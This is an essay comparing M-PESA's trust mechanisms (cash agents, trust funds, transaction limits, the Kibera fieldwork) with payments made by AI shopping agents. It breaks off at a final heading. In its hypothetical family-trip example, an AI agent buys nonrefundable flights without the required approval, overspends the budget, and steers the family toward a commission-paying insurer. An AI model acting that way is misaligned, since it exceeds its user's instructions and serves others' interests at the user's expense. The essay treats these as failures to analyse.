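# What mobile money's trust mechanisms can and cannot do for AI agents that pay on users' behalf

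## How mobile money works and how AI agents now pay

Mobile money lets people hold, send and receive money by mobile phone, even if they have no bank account. Customers turn cash into an electronic balance, and back again, at ordinary shops. The best-known service is M-PESA, which the phone company Safaricom launched in Kenya in March 2007. A customer had to hand cash to a shopkeeper, accept a text message in return, and trust that a relative far away could collect the money from a different shopkeeper. Millions of Kenyans had signed up within two years.

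Technology companies now offer AI agents that can shop and pay, and using them requires a similar kind of trust. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps for a user. Like mobile money customers, people who pay through an agent give an intermediary access to their money and mostly cannot watch what it does. Mobile money companies and regulators made this risk tolerable with safeguards for customers' funds, receipts, and procedures for getting a payment back, among other measures. How far the same measures would help with AI agents depends on what each intermediary does with the money. The easiest way to see this is to follow one payment of each kind from start to finish.

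The mobile money industry also uses the word "agent" for shopkeepers who swap cash for electronic money on a provider's behalf, in return for a commission. "Cash agent" is a clearer name for them. The provider is the company that runs the service and owes customers their balances, such as Safaricom for M-PESA.

### One transfer through M-PESA

Suppose that in 2009 a man working in Nairobi wants to send 2,000 shillings, then about $26, to his mother in a village upcountry. *Designing Mobile Money Services* (Mas and Morawczynski, 2009) describes how, before mobile money, people gave cash to a friend who was travelling home, or to bus and shared-taxi companies that had no licence to carry it, and some of that money never arrived. The post office ran a transfer service, but its customers complained of frequent cash shortages.

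To send money to his mother through M-PESA, a customer first gives 2,055 shillings in cash to the clerk at a nearby shop. The clerk sends him the same sum in e-money, an electronic claim on Safaricom that he can turn back into cash. The e-money comes from a stock that the shopkeeper bought in advance and holds in the shop's own M-PESA account. Safaricom then texts a confirmation to both of them. The customer's phone menu has no deposit command, so once he hands over his cash, he has nothing in return until the clerk sends the e-money. A dishonest shopkeeper could keep the cash, and a careless one could enter the wrong phone number. The shop might not even belong to the network. Mas and Morawczynski met Kenyans who feared "fake" M-PESA agents, and others who had lost money in pyramid schemes. Customers could also cheat by passing forged notes, or by having the clerk credit the mother's account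 directly to avoid the transfer fee. Safaricom relied on the shops, its cash agents, to check identity documents and stop customers from avoiding the fee.

Next he sends the money, without a shopkeeper. He enters his mother's number, the amount (2,025 shillings) and his secret PIN. The phone displays the details for him to confirm, then sends them to the M-PESA server in a single encrypted text message. Safaricom takes the 2,025 shillings and a 30-shilling fee from his account, credits hers, and texts a receipt. The most likely problem at this stage is that he mistypes the number. Mas and Radcliffe's *Mobile Payments Go Viral* calls sending money to the wrong person the most common source of error, and a stranger who receives it may spend it. A thief with the phone and the PIN could empty the account. Safaricom's system could also go down, which Mas and Radcliffe say happened often in the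 early years, or Safaricom could lose the money behind the balances, which it kept in pooled accounts at regulated banks.

His mother withdraws the money at a shop near her home. She selects a withdrawal on her phone and enters the number posted in the shop, the amount and her PIN. Safaricom moves 2,000 shillings of e-money from her account to the shop's and charges her a fee of 25 shillings, and the clerk gives her the cash. The clerk could short-change her or invent a surcharge, but a more common problem was that the shop had run out of cash. Customers who wanted a large sum sometimes had to collect it in parts over several days.

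The transfer has cost the family 55 shillings, none of it paid directly to a shopkeeper. Safaricom keeps the 30-shilling transfer fee and passes on the other 25 as commission, 10 for the deposit and 15 for the withdrawal. About 30% of the commission typically goes to "master agents", the wholesalers who keep the shops supplied with cash and e-money.

### From 750 shops to 30 million cash agents

A team at Vodafone in London originally designed M-PESA for repaying small loans, with seed money from the British government's aid department. Safaricom noticed during the trials that customers used it differently and rebuilt the service around the slogan "send money home". It opened nationwide with 750 shops. Customers and shops made frequent errors in the first months, and callers waited days to get through to the helpline, but nearly 256,000 people registered in the first three months. The total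 reached six million after two years and nine million, or 40% of Kenyan adults, by November 2009. M-PESA then had 16,900 outlets, compared with 840 bank branches in the country.

The design of the service explains only part of M-PESA's growth in Kenya. A Tanzanian version, launched in April 2008, had just over 100,000 customers a year later. In Kenya, Safaricom had advantages that did not come from its safeguards, including around 80% of the mobile phone market and many city workers with families in the countryside. M-PESA's growth there is therefore weaker evidence for any one trust mechanism than it looks.

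Mobile money eventually spread to 102 countries, which had 347 services and 2.3 billion registered accounts in 2025, according to *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026), published by the mobile operators' association GSMA. Customers used only about a quarter of those accounts, 593 million, in a given month. About $2.1 trillion passed through the accounts during the year. The industry took 20 years to reach $1 trillion in annual transactions and only four more to reach $2 trillion, according to GSMA's *Mobile Money accounted for $2 trillion in transactions in 2025* (2026). Shopkeepers remain central as cash agents. Storchi counted 30 million registered cash agents, 11 million of them active each month, who turned $430 billion of cash into e-money in 2025. Kenya alone has more than 600,000, according to *M-Pesa, Airtel Money Hit Over 600K Mobile Money Agents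 in Kenya* (Sakwa, 2026).

### One purchase by an AI agent

Suppose a mother asks an AI agent to find football boots for her son, in his size, for under $60. Five parties take part: the mother, who is the user; the AI company that built and runs the agent; the card issuer, which is the bank that gave her the card; the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, which carries messages between banks and sets the rules; and the merchant, who sells the boots.

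The mother has already added her card to a wallet run by the AI company. The AI agent searches online shops, compares what it finds and fills a basket. In ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, the user then reviews the items and the total and approves the purchase, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. The card network then issues a payment token, a substitute for the card number that can be tied to one AI agent, merchant or amount. The AI agent uses the token at the merchant's checkout. The merchant's bank sends a request through the network to the card issuer, which accepts or declines it like any other card payment. If the issuer accepts, the charge appears on the mother's statement and the merchant ships the boots.

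The token removes one old danger by hiding the real card number from both the merchant and the AI agent, but the purchase can still go wrong. The mother may leave something out of her instruction, such as whether her son plays on grass or indoors. The AI agent may misread the instruction or rely on a false product page. The AI company could take money from shops to favour their goods. The merchant may send faulty boots, or none. A fraud filter at the card issuer or the network may approve a thief's purchase or block an honest one, and Constantin reports OpenAI's warning that risk systems can flag legitimate purchases by AI agents as fraud.

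Such payments had not spread far by late 2026. ChatGPT Wallet opened only to US subscribers on OpenAI's Pro plan, Amazon bars AI agents from buying on its site, and United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reports that the operator of UPI, India's national instant-payment system, had planned to let AI agents make small payments without approval each time, but put the launch on hold in September while it awaited clearance from the central bank. M-PESA gained a feature named AI Pay in October, but Ngugi's *Safaricom AI Pay Lets M-PESA Users Scan Receipts to Pay* (2026) describes a tool that fills in a payee's details from a scanned receipt rather than choosing what to buy.

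### Whom the intermediary works for

The cash agent works for the provider, and nobody in the shop thinks the clerk represents the customer. Safaricom pays the commission, sets the prices and can change the terms when it dislikes the results. Early on, it paid cash agents a bounty for each customer they registered. Some left the paperwork incomplete, so Safaricom began holding back half the bounty until the customer made a first deposit.

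AI companies present the AI agent as working for the user. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes helping people complete purchases and "giving their agents a way to pay", where "their" implies that the agents belong to the users. The user gives the instructions, but the AI company trains the model, runs it and decides how to make money from it. Who pays for the agent's mistakes depends partly on whether the law would treat it as the user's representative or the company's.

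Cash agents and AI agents also do different work. A cash agent swaps shillings for the same number of shillings, and the customer can check the swap at the counter by counting the notes and reading a text message. An AI agent chooses a product, a seller and a set of terms. The user may not discover a poor choice until the parcel arrives, and may never learn that a better offer existed. A cash agent also has its own capital in the business, whereas an AI agent has no assets that anyone could take. The user therefore bears the loss from its mistakes unless some person or company is liable for them.

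A payment arrangement is accountable for a loss when someone identifiable must explain the loss and compensate the user for it. A company that refunds angry customers only when it chooses to does not meet this standard, because it has no obligation to pay. "Identifiable" means that the user can tell whom to approach without first settling a dispute among several companies. Users may also get an explanation without compensation, as when a helpline fully explains what happened but refuses to pay, or compensation without an explanation. If a bank refunds a charge and nobody learns why the AI agent made it, the agent may well make it again.

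### A family trip with five failures

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, imagines a person who asks an AI agent to plan a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own AI agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The merchants deliver exactly what the family's agent ordered, but it isn't the trip the family asked for.

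In the story, the parent approves the plan once and leaves the purchases to the AI agent. A parent who had to approve each booking might have noticed the dates. Such approval is common today, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa expects people to approve most purchases at first. Few in the industry seem to expect this to last. Wagman describes an AI agent that needs approval for every purchase as a faster checkout button. OpenAI expects its users to eventually set limits on spending, categories or time periods and leave the rest to the AI agent. In The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, Visa's Jack Forestell imagines a user approving a thousand purchases before the AI agent asks whether it should stop checking.

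A fuller version of the trip example can illustrate every main way such a payment can fail. The parent names a weekend, asks for a beach holiday with checked bags, sets a $5,000 limit and tells the AI agent to ask before buying anything nonrefundable. The agent spends $3,000 on flights, $1,800 on a hotel, $400 on a hire car and $300 on travel insurance, for a total of $5,500.

| Failure | Meaning | On the trip |
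|---|---|---|
| Slip | Wrong payee or amount | The $400 for the car goes to a firm whose name is almost the same as that of the firm the AI agent had selected. |
| Overreach | Beyond the instruction | The AI agent buys nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend without asking, and the whole trip runs $500 over the limit. |
| Misjudgment | Within limits but wrong for the user | The hotel fits the budget and the dates the parent gave, but it is 40 minutes from the beach. |
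| Deception | Misled by a third party | The airline's AI agent offers a "better" fare and does not mention that it leaves out the checked bags. |
| Divided loyalty | Steered by someone else's money | The insurer pays the AI company a commission, and an equivalent policy costs $180 elsewhere. |

The misdirected car payment, the $500 excess and the insurer's commission are additions to Wagman's original example, in which the family pays the right companies and stays within its budget. Wagman does warn that an AI company earning fees or advertising money from merchants would have a conflict of interest that its users could not see. OpenAI took no cut of purchases when it launched its wallet.

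Some of these failures closely resemble ones that can occur in the transfer from Nairobi. The misdirected car payment is like a transfer to a mistyped phone number, and the airline's offer misleads the AI agent much as a fake cash agent misleads customers. Misjudgment has almost no counterpart in mobile money, because a cash agent makes no choices on the customer's behalf. The most obvious danger at the M-PESA counter, a shopkeeper who keeps the cash, has no exact match in the trip example. An AI agent can't keep money for itself, so the nearest equivalent is a commission that goes to the company behind it.

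The failures can also be hard to tell apart from outside. The AI agent may have chosen the hotel because it gave too much weight to price and too little to distance, which is misjudgment. The hotel may also have lied about the distance in its listing, or paid to appear first. The parent sees the same badly located hotel in each case, and would need a record of why the AI agent chose it to know which failure occurred.

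Wagman lists who could bear the loss when an AI agent's payment goes wrong: the user who gave an ambiguous instruction, the company whose model misread it, the merchant whose own AI agent extracted worse terms, the platform that ranked the options, and the payment provider that carried out the transaction. According to Wagman, no rule currently determines which of them should bear it.

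## Why customers trusted the company but not the shop

Many early M-PESA customers handed cash to shopkeepers they suspected of stealing. Morawczynski and Miscione conclude in *Examining Trust in Mobile Banking Transactions* that these customers trusted Safaricom, the company behind the shops. If so, people might let an AI agent spend their money without trusting the agent, as long as they trusted a company behind it. But the Kenyan evidence comes from a small study, and it isn't obvious which company would do for AI agents what Safaricom did for the shops.

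### Trust and reliance

Morawczynski and Miscione treat trust as an expectation that someone else will meet their obligations, act predictably and be fair even when they have a chance to take advantage. People learn such expectations from experience and revise them as they find out more.

Interpersonal trust is trust in a particular person, built through repeated dealings. Institutional trust is trust in an organisation and its arrangements, and it can last through a complete change of staff. Extended trust is a general willingness to cooperate with strangers. Presumptive trust depends on a stranger's role. For example, airline passengers trust a pilot they have never met because they trust the system that trains and licenses pilots.

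People can also rely on someone without trusting them. A family with only one shop in walking distance will buy there even if they think the owner cheats. In sales figures, their purchases look the same as those of customers who trust the owner. The difference shows when a better option appears, because customers who were only relying on the shop will leave. M-PESA's rapid growth therefore does not prove that Kenyans trusted it.

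### One shop in Kibera

In 2007 Kibera, a large slum in Nairobi, had five M-PESA shops but no bank branches or money transfer offices. Residents had to travel into town for those. From September to December that year, the researchers visited the busiest M-PESA shop, a phone shop named Eva's Impressions, once or twice a week. They counted 50 to 65 transactions a day in its logbook, watched what happened at the counter, and interviewed customers, non-users and cash agents. Two Swahili-speaking assistants, one of whom lived in Kibera, helped them.

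M-PESA shared a channel with ordinary text messages, and the channel became congested at busy times. Some transactions then failed, and others went through without a confirmation text. Customers blamed the shop. One man handed over a cash deposit to send to his relatives, waited nearly an hour for the text and then had to leave for work. He came back the next day and demanded his "stolen" money. The clerk told him it was "in the system", but he kept arguing until she called Safaricom to reverse the transaction and returned his cash.

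Another customer had deposited 400 shillings and found 399 in his account. He accused the shop of stealing the missing shilling, but Safaricom had charged it as a fee for checking his balance. The clerk showed him a leaflet listing the charges, and he stamped out with it. Most of the cash agents the researchers interviewed had faced similar accusations.

Some customers exploited this suspicion. According to the clerk, people who owed money brought their creditor to the shop and tried to withdraw more than they had in their account. When she refused, they told the creditor she was lying. The trick made sense only if the creditor could believe that a clerk would keep a customer's money.

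Customers were much more confident in Safaricom. A man named Andrew told the researchers he feared that his bank would collapse because its president was giving too much of the "common man's" money to the Kenyan president's election campaign. He didn't have this fear about Safaricom because its chief executive, Michael Joseph, belonged to none of Kenya's tribes, so Andrew believed the company would stay out of "tribal politics". His reasoning had nothing to do with how Safaricom protected customers' balances. Other customers also thought well of Joseph.

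Congestion on Safaricom's own network delayed the messages, but customers blamed the clerks. Safaricom's reputation may therefore have depended partly on customers not knowing that its network was at fault.

### How far the study can be trusted

Researchers who spend months in a shop can hear why customers are angry and see what ends an argument. A questionnaire would probably have missed the man with the creditor, or the shilling. But observations at one busy shop cannot show what share of M-PESA's customers distrusted cash agents, or whether confidence in Safaricom caused people to sign up. Testing that cause would require a comparison with similar people who trusted the company less. Morawczynski and Miscione call their findings preliminary. They recorded suspicions of theft but did not measure theft itself. Researchers in Ghana later measured how often cash agents overcharged.

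Safaricom, whose reputation was under study, helped with the wider research project. In her doctoral thesis, *Examining the Adoption, Usage and Outcomes of Mobile Money Services*, Morawczynski (2010) thanks Pauline Vaughan of Safaricom for giving her access to cash agents and customers and for commenting on several papers. Such help is common in fieldwork, and the published account includes Safaricom's network failures.

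A longer study, *Trustworthy Mobile Transactions* (Morawczynski and Miscione, 2010), supports the main finding with fourteen months of fieldwork in one urban and one rural location. Customers at first trusted Safaricom but not the cash agents, then came to trust the agents more as they dealt with them more often. Morawczynski and Miscione argue that mobile banking needed all four kinds of trust: interpersonal, extended, presumptive and institutional.

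Some of the suspicion in Kibera seems to have come from unfamiliarity. Many customers there had joined only a few months earlier and used M-PESA once a month or less, and all the clerks at Eva's lived outside the slum. Confidence in Safaricom may have kept customers using the service until they knew the clerks.

### Where the confidence in Safaricom came from

Safaricom had run a mobile phone service since 1997 and had 9.5 million subscribers by May 2008. Many M-PESA customers had used that service for years before they trusted the company with their savings. They had also done something close to making a deposit when they bought prepaid airtime, because they gave a shopkeeper cash for a scratch card and then saw credit appear on their phones. Eva's sold these cards before it offered M-PESA.

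Safaricom then made thousands of independent shops look and work like parts of one company. According to Mas and Radcliffe, it put its green branding on the shops and hired an outside firm to train their staff. It also set the same prices everywhere. A woman collecting money in a village she had never visited could recognise the shop and know the fee in advance. In the longer study's terms, this created presumptive trust, because she could expect any clerk to follow Safaricom's procedure. With the price leaflet at Eva's, the clerk could likewise show an angry customer the charge Safaricom had set, rather than ask the customer to take her word for it.

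### The case that customers had little choice

Given Safaricom's dominance of the Kenyan mobile market, another possible explanation is that customers used M-PESA because it belonged to the phone company they already had and because the other ways of sending money were worse. One woman at Eva's was sending bus fare to a friend who had been robbed. She had never had a bank account and knew of no other way to send the money. She seems to have relied on M-PESA whether or not she trusted Safaricom.

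Other customers did have a choice. Most of the people who told the researchers they stored money in M-PESA also had at least one bank account in town. They said they used M-PESA because travelling to the bank took time and money. Their choice shows that they trusted Safaricom enough to leave money with it, but not that they trusted it more than a bank. Andrew did compare the two, and he favoured Safaricom. He also thought it wise to spread his money over several accounts, which suggests he did not fully trust any one institution.

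Vodacom's M-Pesa service in Tanzania had the same name and basic design as Safaricom's in Kenya, but it started slowly. Safaricom reported close to two million customers after its first year, almost twenty times as many as Vodacom had at the same stage. The name and design were therefore not enough to win customers quickly. However, the comparison can't separate trust from market power, because Vodacom had a smaller share of its market. Fewer people were already its customers, so fewer had experience of the company and fewer could easily receive a transfer. Either difference could explain the slow start.

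The two explanations also overlap, because Safaricom's large market share meant that millions of customers had years of experience with the company, which helped them trust it. Morawczynski's thesis adds that M-PESA grew because it helped people do things they already did, such as sending money home and saving. On this account, people adopted M-PESA because they needed it, and trust in Safaricom removed an obstacle. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, though it gives trust a smaller role than the contrast between company and shop might suggest.

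### The argument applied to AI agents

The case for copying this arrangement has three premises:

1. People will pay through an intermediary they do not trust if they trust an institution that controls the intermediary and answers for its failures.
2. Some institution controls AI agents in this way and will answer for their failures.
3. Users know which institution it is, and they trust it.

If all three are true, users do not need to trust the AI agent itself.

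The evidence from Kibera supports the first premise, but only for a narrow kind of failure. Customers and clerks argued about whether money had arrived and how much was there, and Safaricom could settle both questions from its own records. An AI agent's slip, such as sending $400 to the wrong car hire firm on the family trip, is similar. Misjudgment is harder to settle because no company has a record that proves a hotel 40 minutes from the beach was the wrong choice, so even a trusted institution might not know whether it owed the family anything.

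Experience may also teach users less about AI agents than it taught mobile money customers about clerks. A customer who counted the cash ten times and found the right amount each time had good reason to trust the clerk more, but someone whose AI agent has bought ten insurance policies may have overpaid for all of them without finding out.

Safaricom was also a separate business from the shops, and it had an interest in catching dishonest shopkeepers, who might drive away its customers. An AI company builds and runs its own agent. If the agent favours an insurer that pays commission, the company receives the money, so a user who suspects the agent of divided loyalty has reason to suspect the company too, and trust in the company can't make up for distrust of the agent.

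### Which institution could answer for an AI agent

The AI company has the most control because it can change how the agent behaves. It can also see what the user asked for and what the agent did, so it is the obvious institution to explain a bad purchase. But it normally does not hold the user's money, and it may earn more from some purchases than from others.

A bank is further removed from the agent and already handles payment disputes. US law has also given people reasons to trust banks with electronic payments. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, credits the rules around the Electronic Fund Transfer Act with giving consumers the confidence to move from cash and cheques to debit cards and bank transfers. The association warns that AI agents may create new gaps in those rules.

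Some banks have already limited their liability for what AI agents do. Neely (2026) reports in *The first agent payment was a pizza* that Citi changed its terms so that customers who give an outside company's AI agent access to their account bear the losses, even if hackers cause them. Wells Fargo holds customers liable for everything their agent does until they notify the bank. Whatever the legal force of these terms, they give customers little reason to expect either bank to cover an AI agent's mistake.

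Card networks come closest to Safaricom in their ability to set common rules for intermediaries that other companies run. PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe* describes Visa's "know your agent" scheme. Visa verifies the AI agent's cryptographic identity and links it to an authenticated customer and a payment credential. The agent can then give the merchant a digital signature that carries limits on spending, types of merchant and timing. Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* explains that Visa also wants a log of the agent's actions, so that the parties to a dispute can check what the user approved. Visa's representative, Chitalia, said rules would be needed "to hold parties accountable". But cardholders have their account with a bank, and most have never dealt with Visa directly, so Visa could make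 other companies answer for a loss without being the company that customers turn to.

Sometimes the agent belongs to the seller. Neely describes the first British purchase in which an AI agent used a bank payment without a card, a trial involving Lloyds Bank and the payments firm TrueLayer. The customer bought pizzas from Papa Johns, and according to TrueLayer, the agent belonged to Papa Johns. Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* that more companies are deploying AI agents to deal with their customers. A customer might feel safe because a familiar bank takes part, while the seller's software decides which options to show.

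### What happens when responsibility is split

When the clerk at Eva's could not satisfy the man with the missing deposit, she called Safaricom, the one company that ran the phone network, kept the record of balances and set the rules for the shop. With AI agent payments, different companies do these jobs. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) covers a discussion at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a US payments company owned by large banks. The panel discussed the problem that a bank may see what an AI agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

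On the family trip, the parent's bank would see four charges, but not the budget, the correct weekend or the instruction to ask before buying anything nonrefundable. The AI company would know all three, but the bank would control the card account. If the AI agent's signature included the spending limit, the system could refuse the charge that exceeded it, but could still approve flights for the wrong weekend. The bank might then tell the parent that the charges were valid, the AI company might say the instruction was unclear, and the airline might say it delivered the tickets the agent ordered.

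Users can still get help with a problem when responsibility is split this way. Card payments also involve several companies, but a cardholder can take a dispute to the card issuer while the others work out among themselves who pays. AI agent payments could work the same way if one company agreed to be the user's first point of contact and had a duty to pay, and if the companies behind it shared enough information to explain the loss.

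Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed these problems in *Payments in the Age of AI Agents*, a speech at the Sibos financial conference in Miami in September 2026. Daly (2026), in *Fed's Waller Eyes Agentic AI Commerce*, reports that Waller distinguished agents that help with a search while the buyer stays in control from agents with authority to shop and pay. Waller said the second kind could increase the risk of unintended purchases and called for stronger trust mechanisms. He thought this kind might be well suited to business purchases, because they often recur and follow rules such as budget limits and lists of approved suppliers. Such rules also make an AI agent's failures easier to prove, much as a printed price list helped to settle what a cash agent could charge.

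Waller called the lack of trust between buyers and sellers the biggest barrier to wider use. Sellers and banks have long had to check that a buyer may use a payment method. Waller said that with AI agents, the task becomes "proving that an agent has the authority to pay on the buyer's behalf". That proof would reassure a merchant but would not settle for the buyer who pays when an authorised agent chooses badly. webindia123's *Agentic commerce could significantly reshape payments as adoption scales* (2026) reports that Waller also raised this question of liability. Waller added that fraud detection systems may need recalibrating because their designers had human behaviour in mind.

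In the speech, Waller also asked whether each platform will develop its own standards or whether common standards will let different agents, shops and payment methods work together. He said common standards could help smaller merchants and payment providers compete. They could also force users to go through more companies to get an answer. A single platform that ran the agent, the checkout and the payment would be more like Safaricom, in that users would have one company to call but might have nowhere else to go if they were dissatisfied.

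### Whether users trust any of these institutions yet

According to Mastercard, only one in ten consumers would let an AI agent complete a purchase autonomously, although people are open to using one for research. Few of them have tried such a service, so their answers may be a poor guide to what they will do when it is convenient. Mastercard also says financial institutions see trust as the greatest barrier to adoption, but it has a commercial interest in saying so because it wants to supply the controls that would remove that barrier.

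The evidence on whether people use AI agents to buy things is mixed. Neely reports that in Halloween week Uber received four ride bookings and about 500 food orders from outside companies' AI agents, out of roughly 320 million rides and orders, or about one in 635,000. By contrast, *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) cites Meta's statement that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent, with an average purchase of over $200. People had downloaded the app 10 million times in 40 days.

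These figures measure different things. Uber's low number may reflect how few AI agents could place orders there, and we can't tell from Meta's average how many Muse users bought anything or whether they approved each purchase first. Meta already had a relationship with millions of customers before it offered them a shopping agent, as Safaricom did before it offered mobile money. But Safaricom's customers had been paying it for airtime for years, whereas most people have used Meta's services for free. A better test of trust in Meta would be whether users keep shopping through Muse after it makes an expensive mistake, when they could easily go back to shopping for themselves.

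## Prepaid balances, safeguarded funds and spending limits

Customers in Kibera who suspected an M-PESA shop clerk of stealing could still use the service because the clerk never controlled much of their money. The shop had bought its e-money from Safaricom in advance, so nobody had to carry a customer's deposit from the shop to the company. Once the deposit went through, the clerk had no access to the balance. Card networks now use payment tokens and spending caps to limit how much money an AI agent can access. These controls can stop an agent from emptying an account, but they do little to stop it from booking a hotel in the wrong place.

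### How a deposit and a withdrawal work

A cash agent's float is the cash and e-money it funds with its own capital to serve customers. Each deposit exchanges some of the agent's e-money for cash, and each withdrawal does the reverse.

The 2009 transfer from Nairobi shows how the balances change. Suppose the Nairobi shop starts with 20,000 shillings in cash and 30,000 in e-money, and the shop near the mother's home has 15,000 in cash and 35,000 in e-money. The table leaves out the shops' commissions, which Safaricom pays out of its fees.

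| Balance in shillings | Start | After the deposit | After the transfer | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi shop, cash | 20,000 | 22,055 | 22,055 | 22,055 |
| Village shop, cash | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 13,000 |
| Nairobi shop, e-money | 30,000 | 27,945 | 27,945 | 27,945 |
| Village shop, e-money | 35,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 | 37,000 |
| Son, e-money | 0 | 2,055 | 0 | 0 |
| Mother, e-money | 0 | 0 | 2,025 | 0 |
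| Safaricom's fees, e-money | 0 | 0 | 30 | 55 |
| All e-money | 65,000 | 65,000 | 65,000 | 65,000 |

The Nairobi shop has 50,000 shillings both before and after the deposit, because it gains 2,055 in cash and gives up the same sum in e-money. The notes in the till now belong to the shopkeeper. If the shopkeeper ran off with them that night, the son would still have his 2,055 shillings, because the son's claim is on Safaricom. A bus driver carrying the same sum would have held the family's money for the whole journey.

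Transfers between shops and customers don't change the total amount of e-money. The provider issues new e-money only when someone pays it real money, so a clerk can't give a customer e-money that the shop doesn't have.

Because the float is the shopkeeper's own money, the shop also bears the loss from its mistakes. A clerk who types 20,550 instead of 2,055 sends an extra 18,495 shillings, which the shopkeeper may not get back, so the shop has a strong reason to check the amount.

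### What a dishonest shop could still take

Customers have to hand over cash before they receive e-money in a deposit, and send e-money before they receive cash in a withdrawal. Safaricom records the e-money but not the cash, so it has no record of the theft if a clerk takes a deposit and sends nothing. If a clerk refuses to pay out a withdrawal, Safaricom at least has a record that the customer sent e-money to the shop.

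A customer who waits at the counter for the confirmation text normally faces this risk for a few seconds. In Kibera, network congestion could extend this to an hour. *The National Payment System Regulations, 2014* (Kenya Gazette, 2014) later barred providers from using cash agents unless they could carry out the supporting transfers in real time. If a transfer is late, the provider must tell the payer about the delay and tell the customer when it will complete or cancel the transaction.

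A clerk can also invent a fee. Safaricom's *M-PESA Charges* lists all deposits as free, so any charge for a deposit is unofficial. The swap doesn't protect against this, because the customer pays the extra cash outside the system.

The last problem is a shortage of cash, which can occur without any dishonesty. After the mother's withdrawal, the village shop has 13,000 shillings in cash and cannot pay a neighbour who wants 20,000. Regulation 44 entitles the neighbour to redeem each shilling of e-money for one shilling in cash, subject to the customer agreement. But it sets no deadline and does not require any particular shop to have the cash. The neighbour's money is safe, but he may have to wait for it or travel to another shop.

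### The trust fund behind the balances

The float protects customers from the shop but not from Safaricom. The 65,000 shillings of e-money in the example are entries on a server, and they have value only if Safaricom can pay them out. Safaricom kept the money behind M-PESA balances in pooled bank accounts from the early years, and the 2014 regulations made this kind of arrangement a detailed legal duty.

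Regulation 25 requires a provider to set up a trust and put all the money it receives into a trust fund. The fund must never contain less than the provider owes its customers. The provider may not move the money into its ordinary business account or mix it with anyone else's. A trust separates the customers' money from the provider's, so if the provider went bankrupt, its lenders and suppliers should have no claim on the fund.

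Several other rules support this duty. The central bank vets the trustees, and the provider must submit separate audited accounts for itself and the trust. If the central bank revokes a provider's authorisation, it takes control of the business and tells the banks holding the fund to stop all dealings until they receive instructions. It can then appoint another company to pay the customers. It can also recover any shortfall directly from each trustee, though this helps customers only if the trustees have enough money of their own.

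The regulations also limit the damage from a bank failure. Once a fund exceeds 100 million shillings, no bank may hold more than 25% of it. The rules require at least two well-rated banks, but two could hold only half the fund, so the provider would need more banks or Kenyan government securities for the rest. A single bank failure could still put a quarter of the fund at risk, and the provider would apparently have to cover the loss, because its duty to keep the fund full has no exception for bank failures.

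Kenya may soon replace these rules. In September 2026 the Treasury and the central bank published a draft bill that would repeal their parent Act, the National Payment System Act, and Polity's *Kenya National Payment System Bill, 2026 proposes comprehensive overhaul* (2026) gives 9 October as the deadline for public comments. Parliament last amended the Act in November 2025, through a law on virtual assets, according to Kenya Law's *National Payment System Act* (2011).

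The draft keeps the main protection. Ngugi (2026) explains in *New Bill Could Let M-Pesa and Airtel Money Invest Customer Funds* that customers' money would stay in trust and have to cover everything they were owed, so a provider could not lend out most of it as a bank does. The trust could invest in government securities or interest-bearing accounts. This changes less than Ngugi's title suggests, since the 2014 regulations already allow government securities, and Business Daily's *M-Pesa, Airtel Money can invest customer deposits under new Bill* describes the draft as letting providers "keep investing".

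Who should receive the income from safeguarded funds is still an open question. The 2014 rules direct it to charity or to uses that trust law allows, in consultation with the central bank. Ngugi reports a proposal to share any surplus with customers, which would benefit them. If a provider kept the income, it would have a reason to choose riskier investments.

### A breach in Uganda

A full trust fund does not prevent someone from sending false payment instructions. In October 2020 hackers broke into the systems of Pegasus Technologies, a Ugandan company that connected mobile money services with banks. MTN Uganda and Airtel Uganda, the country's two largest mobile money providers, suspended transfers between bank accounts and mobile wallets. In a joint statement with Stanbic Bank Uganda, they said the incident had not affected customers' balances.

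If so, the companies bore the loss, as they should when safeguards for customers work. The companies still failed to prevent the theft, and their customers temporarily lost a service. The attackers did not need to deceive customers one at a time because they had found a company connected to several large payment systems.

AI agent payments could have a similar weak point. According to Visa's developer documentation, an "Agent Enabler" can connect many companies' AI agents to Visa's network and request payment tokens for all of them. A small AI company can join without building its own connection, but a breach at the enabler could affect the users of every agent it serves.

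Kenya's regulators have focused on hearing about such incidents sooner. The 2014 regulations require providers to report fraud monthly. Business Daily's *M-Pesa, Airtel Money must report all mobile cash theft to CBK* describes a proposal to make them report cyber incidents immediately. Early reports could help the central bank stop further losses but would not replace the money already lost.

### How M-PESA's transaction limits have grown

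Regulation 43 originally limited each e-money transaction to 70,000 shillings and the amount a customer could load in a month to one million. It also let the central bank change these limits without new regulations. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Increase in Mobile Money Transaction and Wallet Limits* (2023) reports that the bank raised the transaction limit to 150,000 shillings under its pandemic measures of 2020 and to 250,000 in August 2023, when it also raised the maximum balance from 300,000 shillings to 500,000.

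Safaricom now allows up to 250,000 shillings (roughly $2,000) per transaction and 500,000 per day, and Business Today lists the same limits for 2026. Because the daily limit equals the maximum balance, a thief with the phone and the PIN could empty a full account in one day with two transfers. The limits cap the largest losses but do little for a customer with 5,000 shillings. The customer's best protection is to keep a small balance, since a thief can't take more than the account contains.

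### Tokens, caps and prepaid wallets for AI agents

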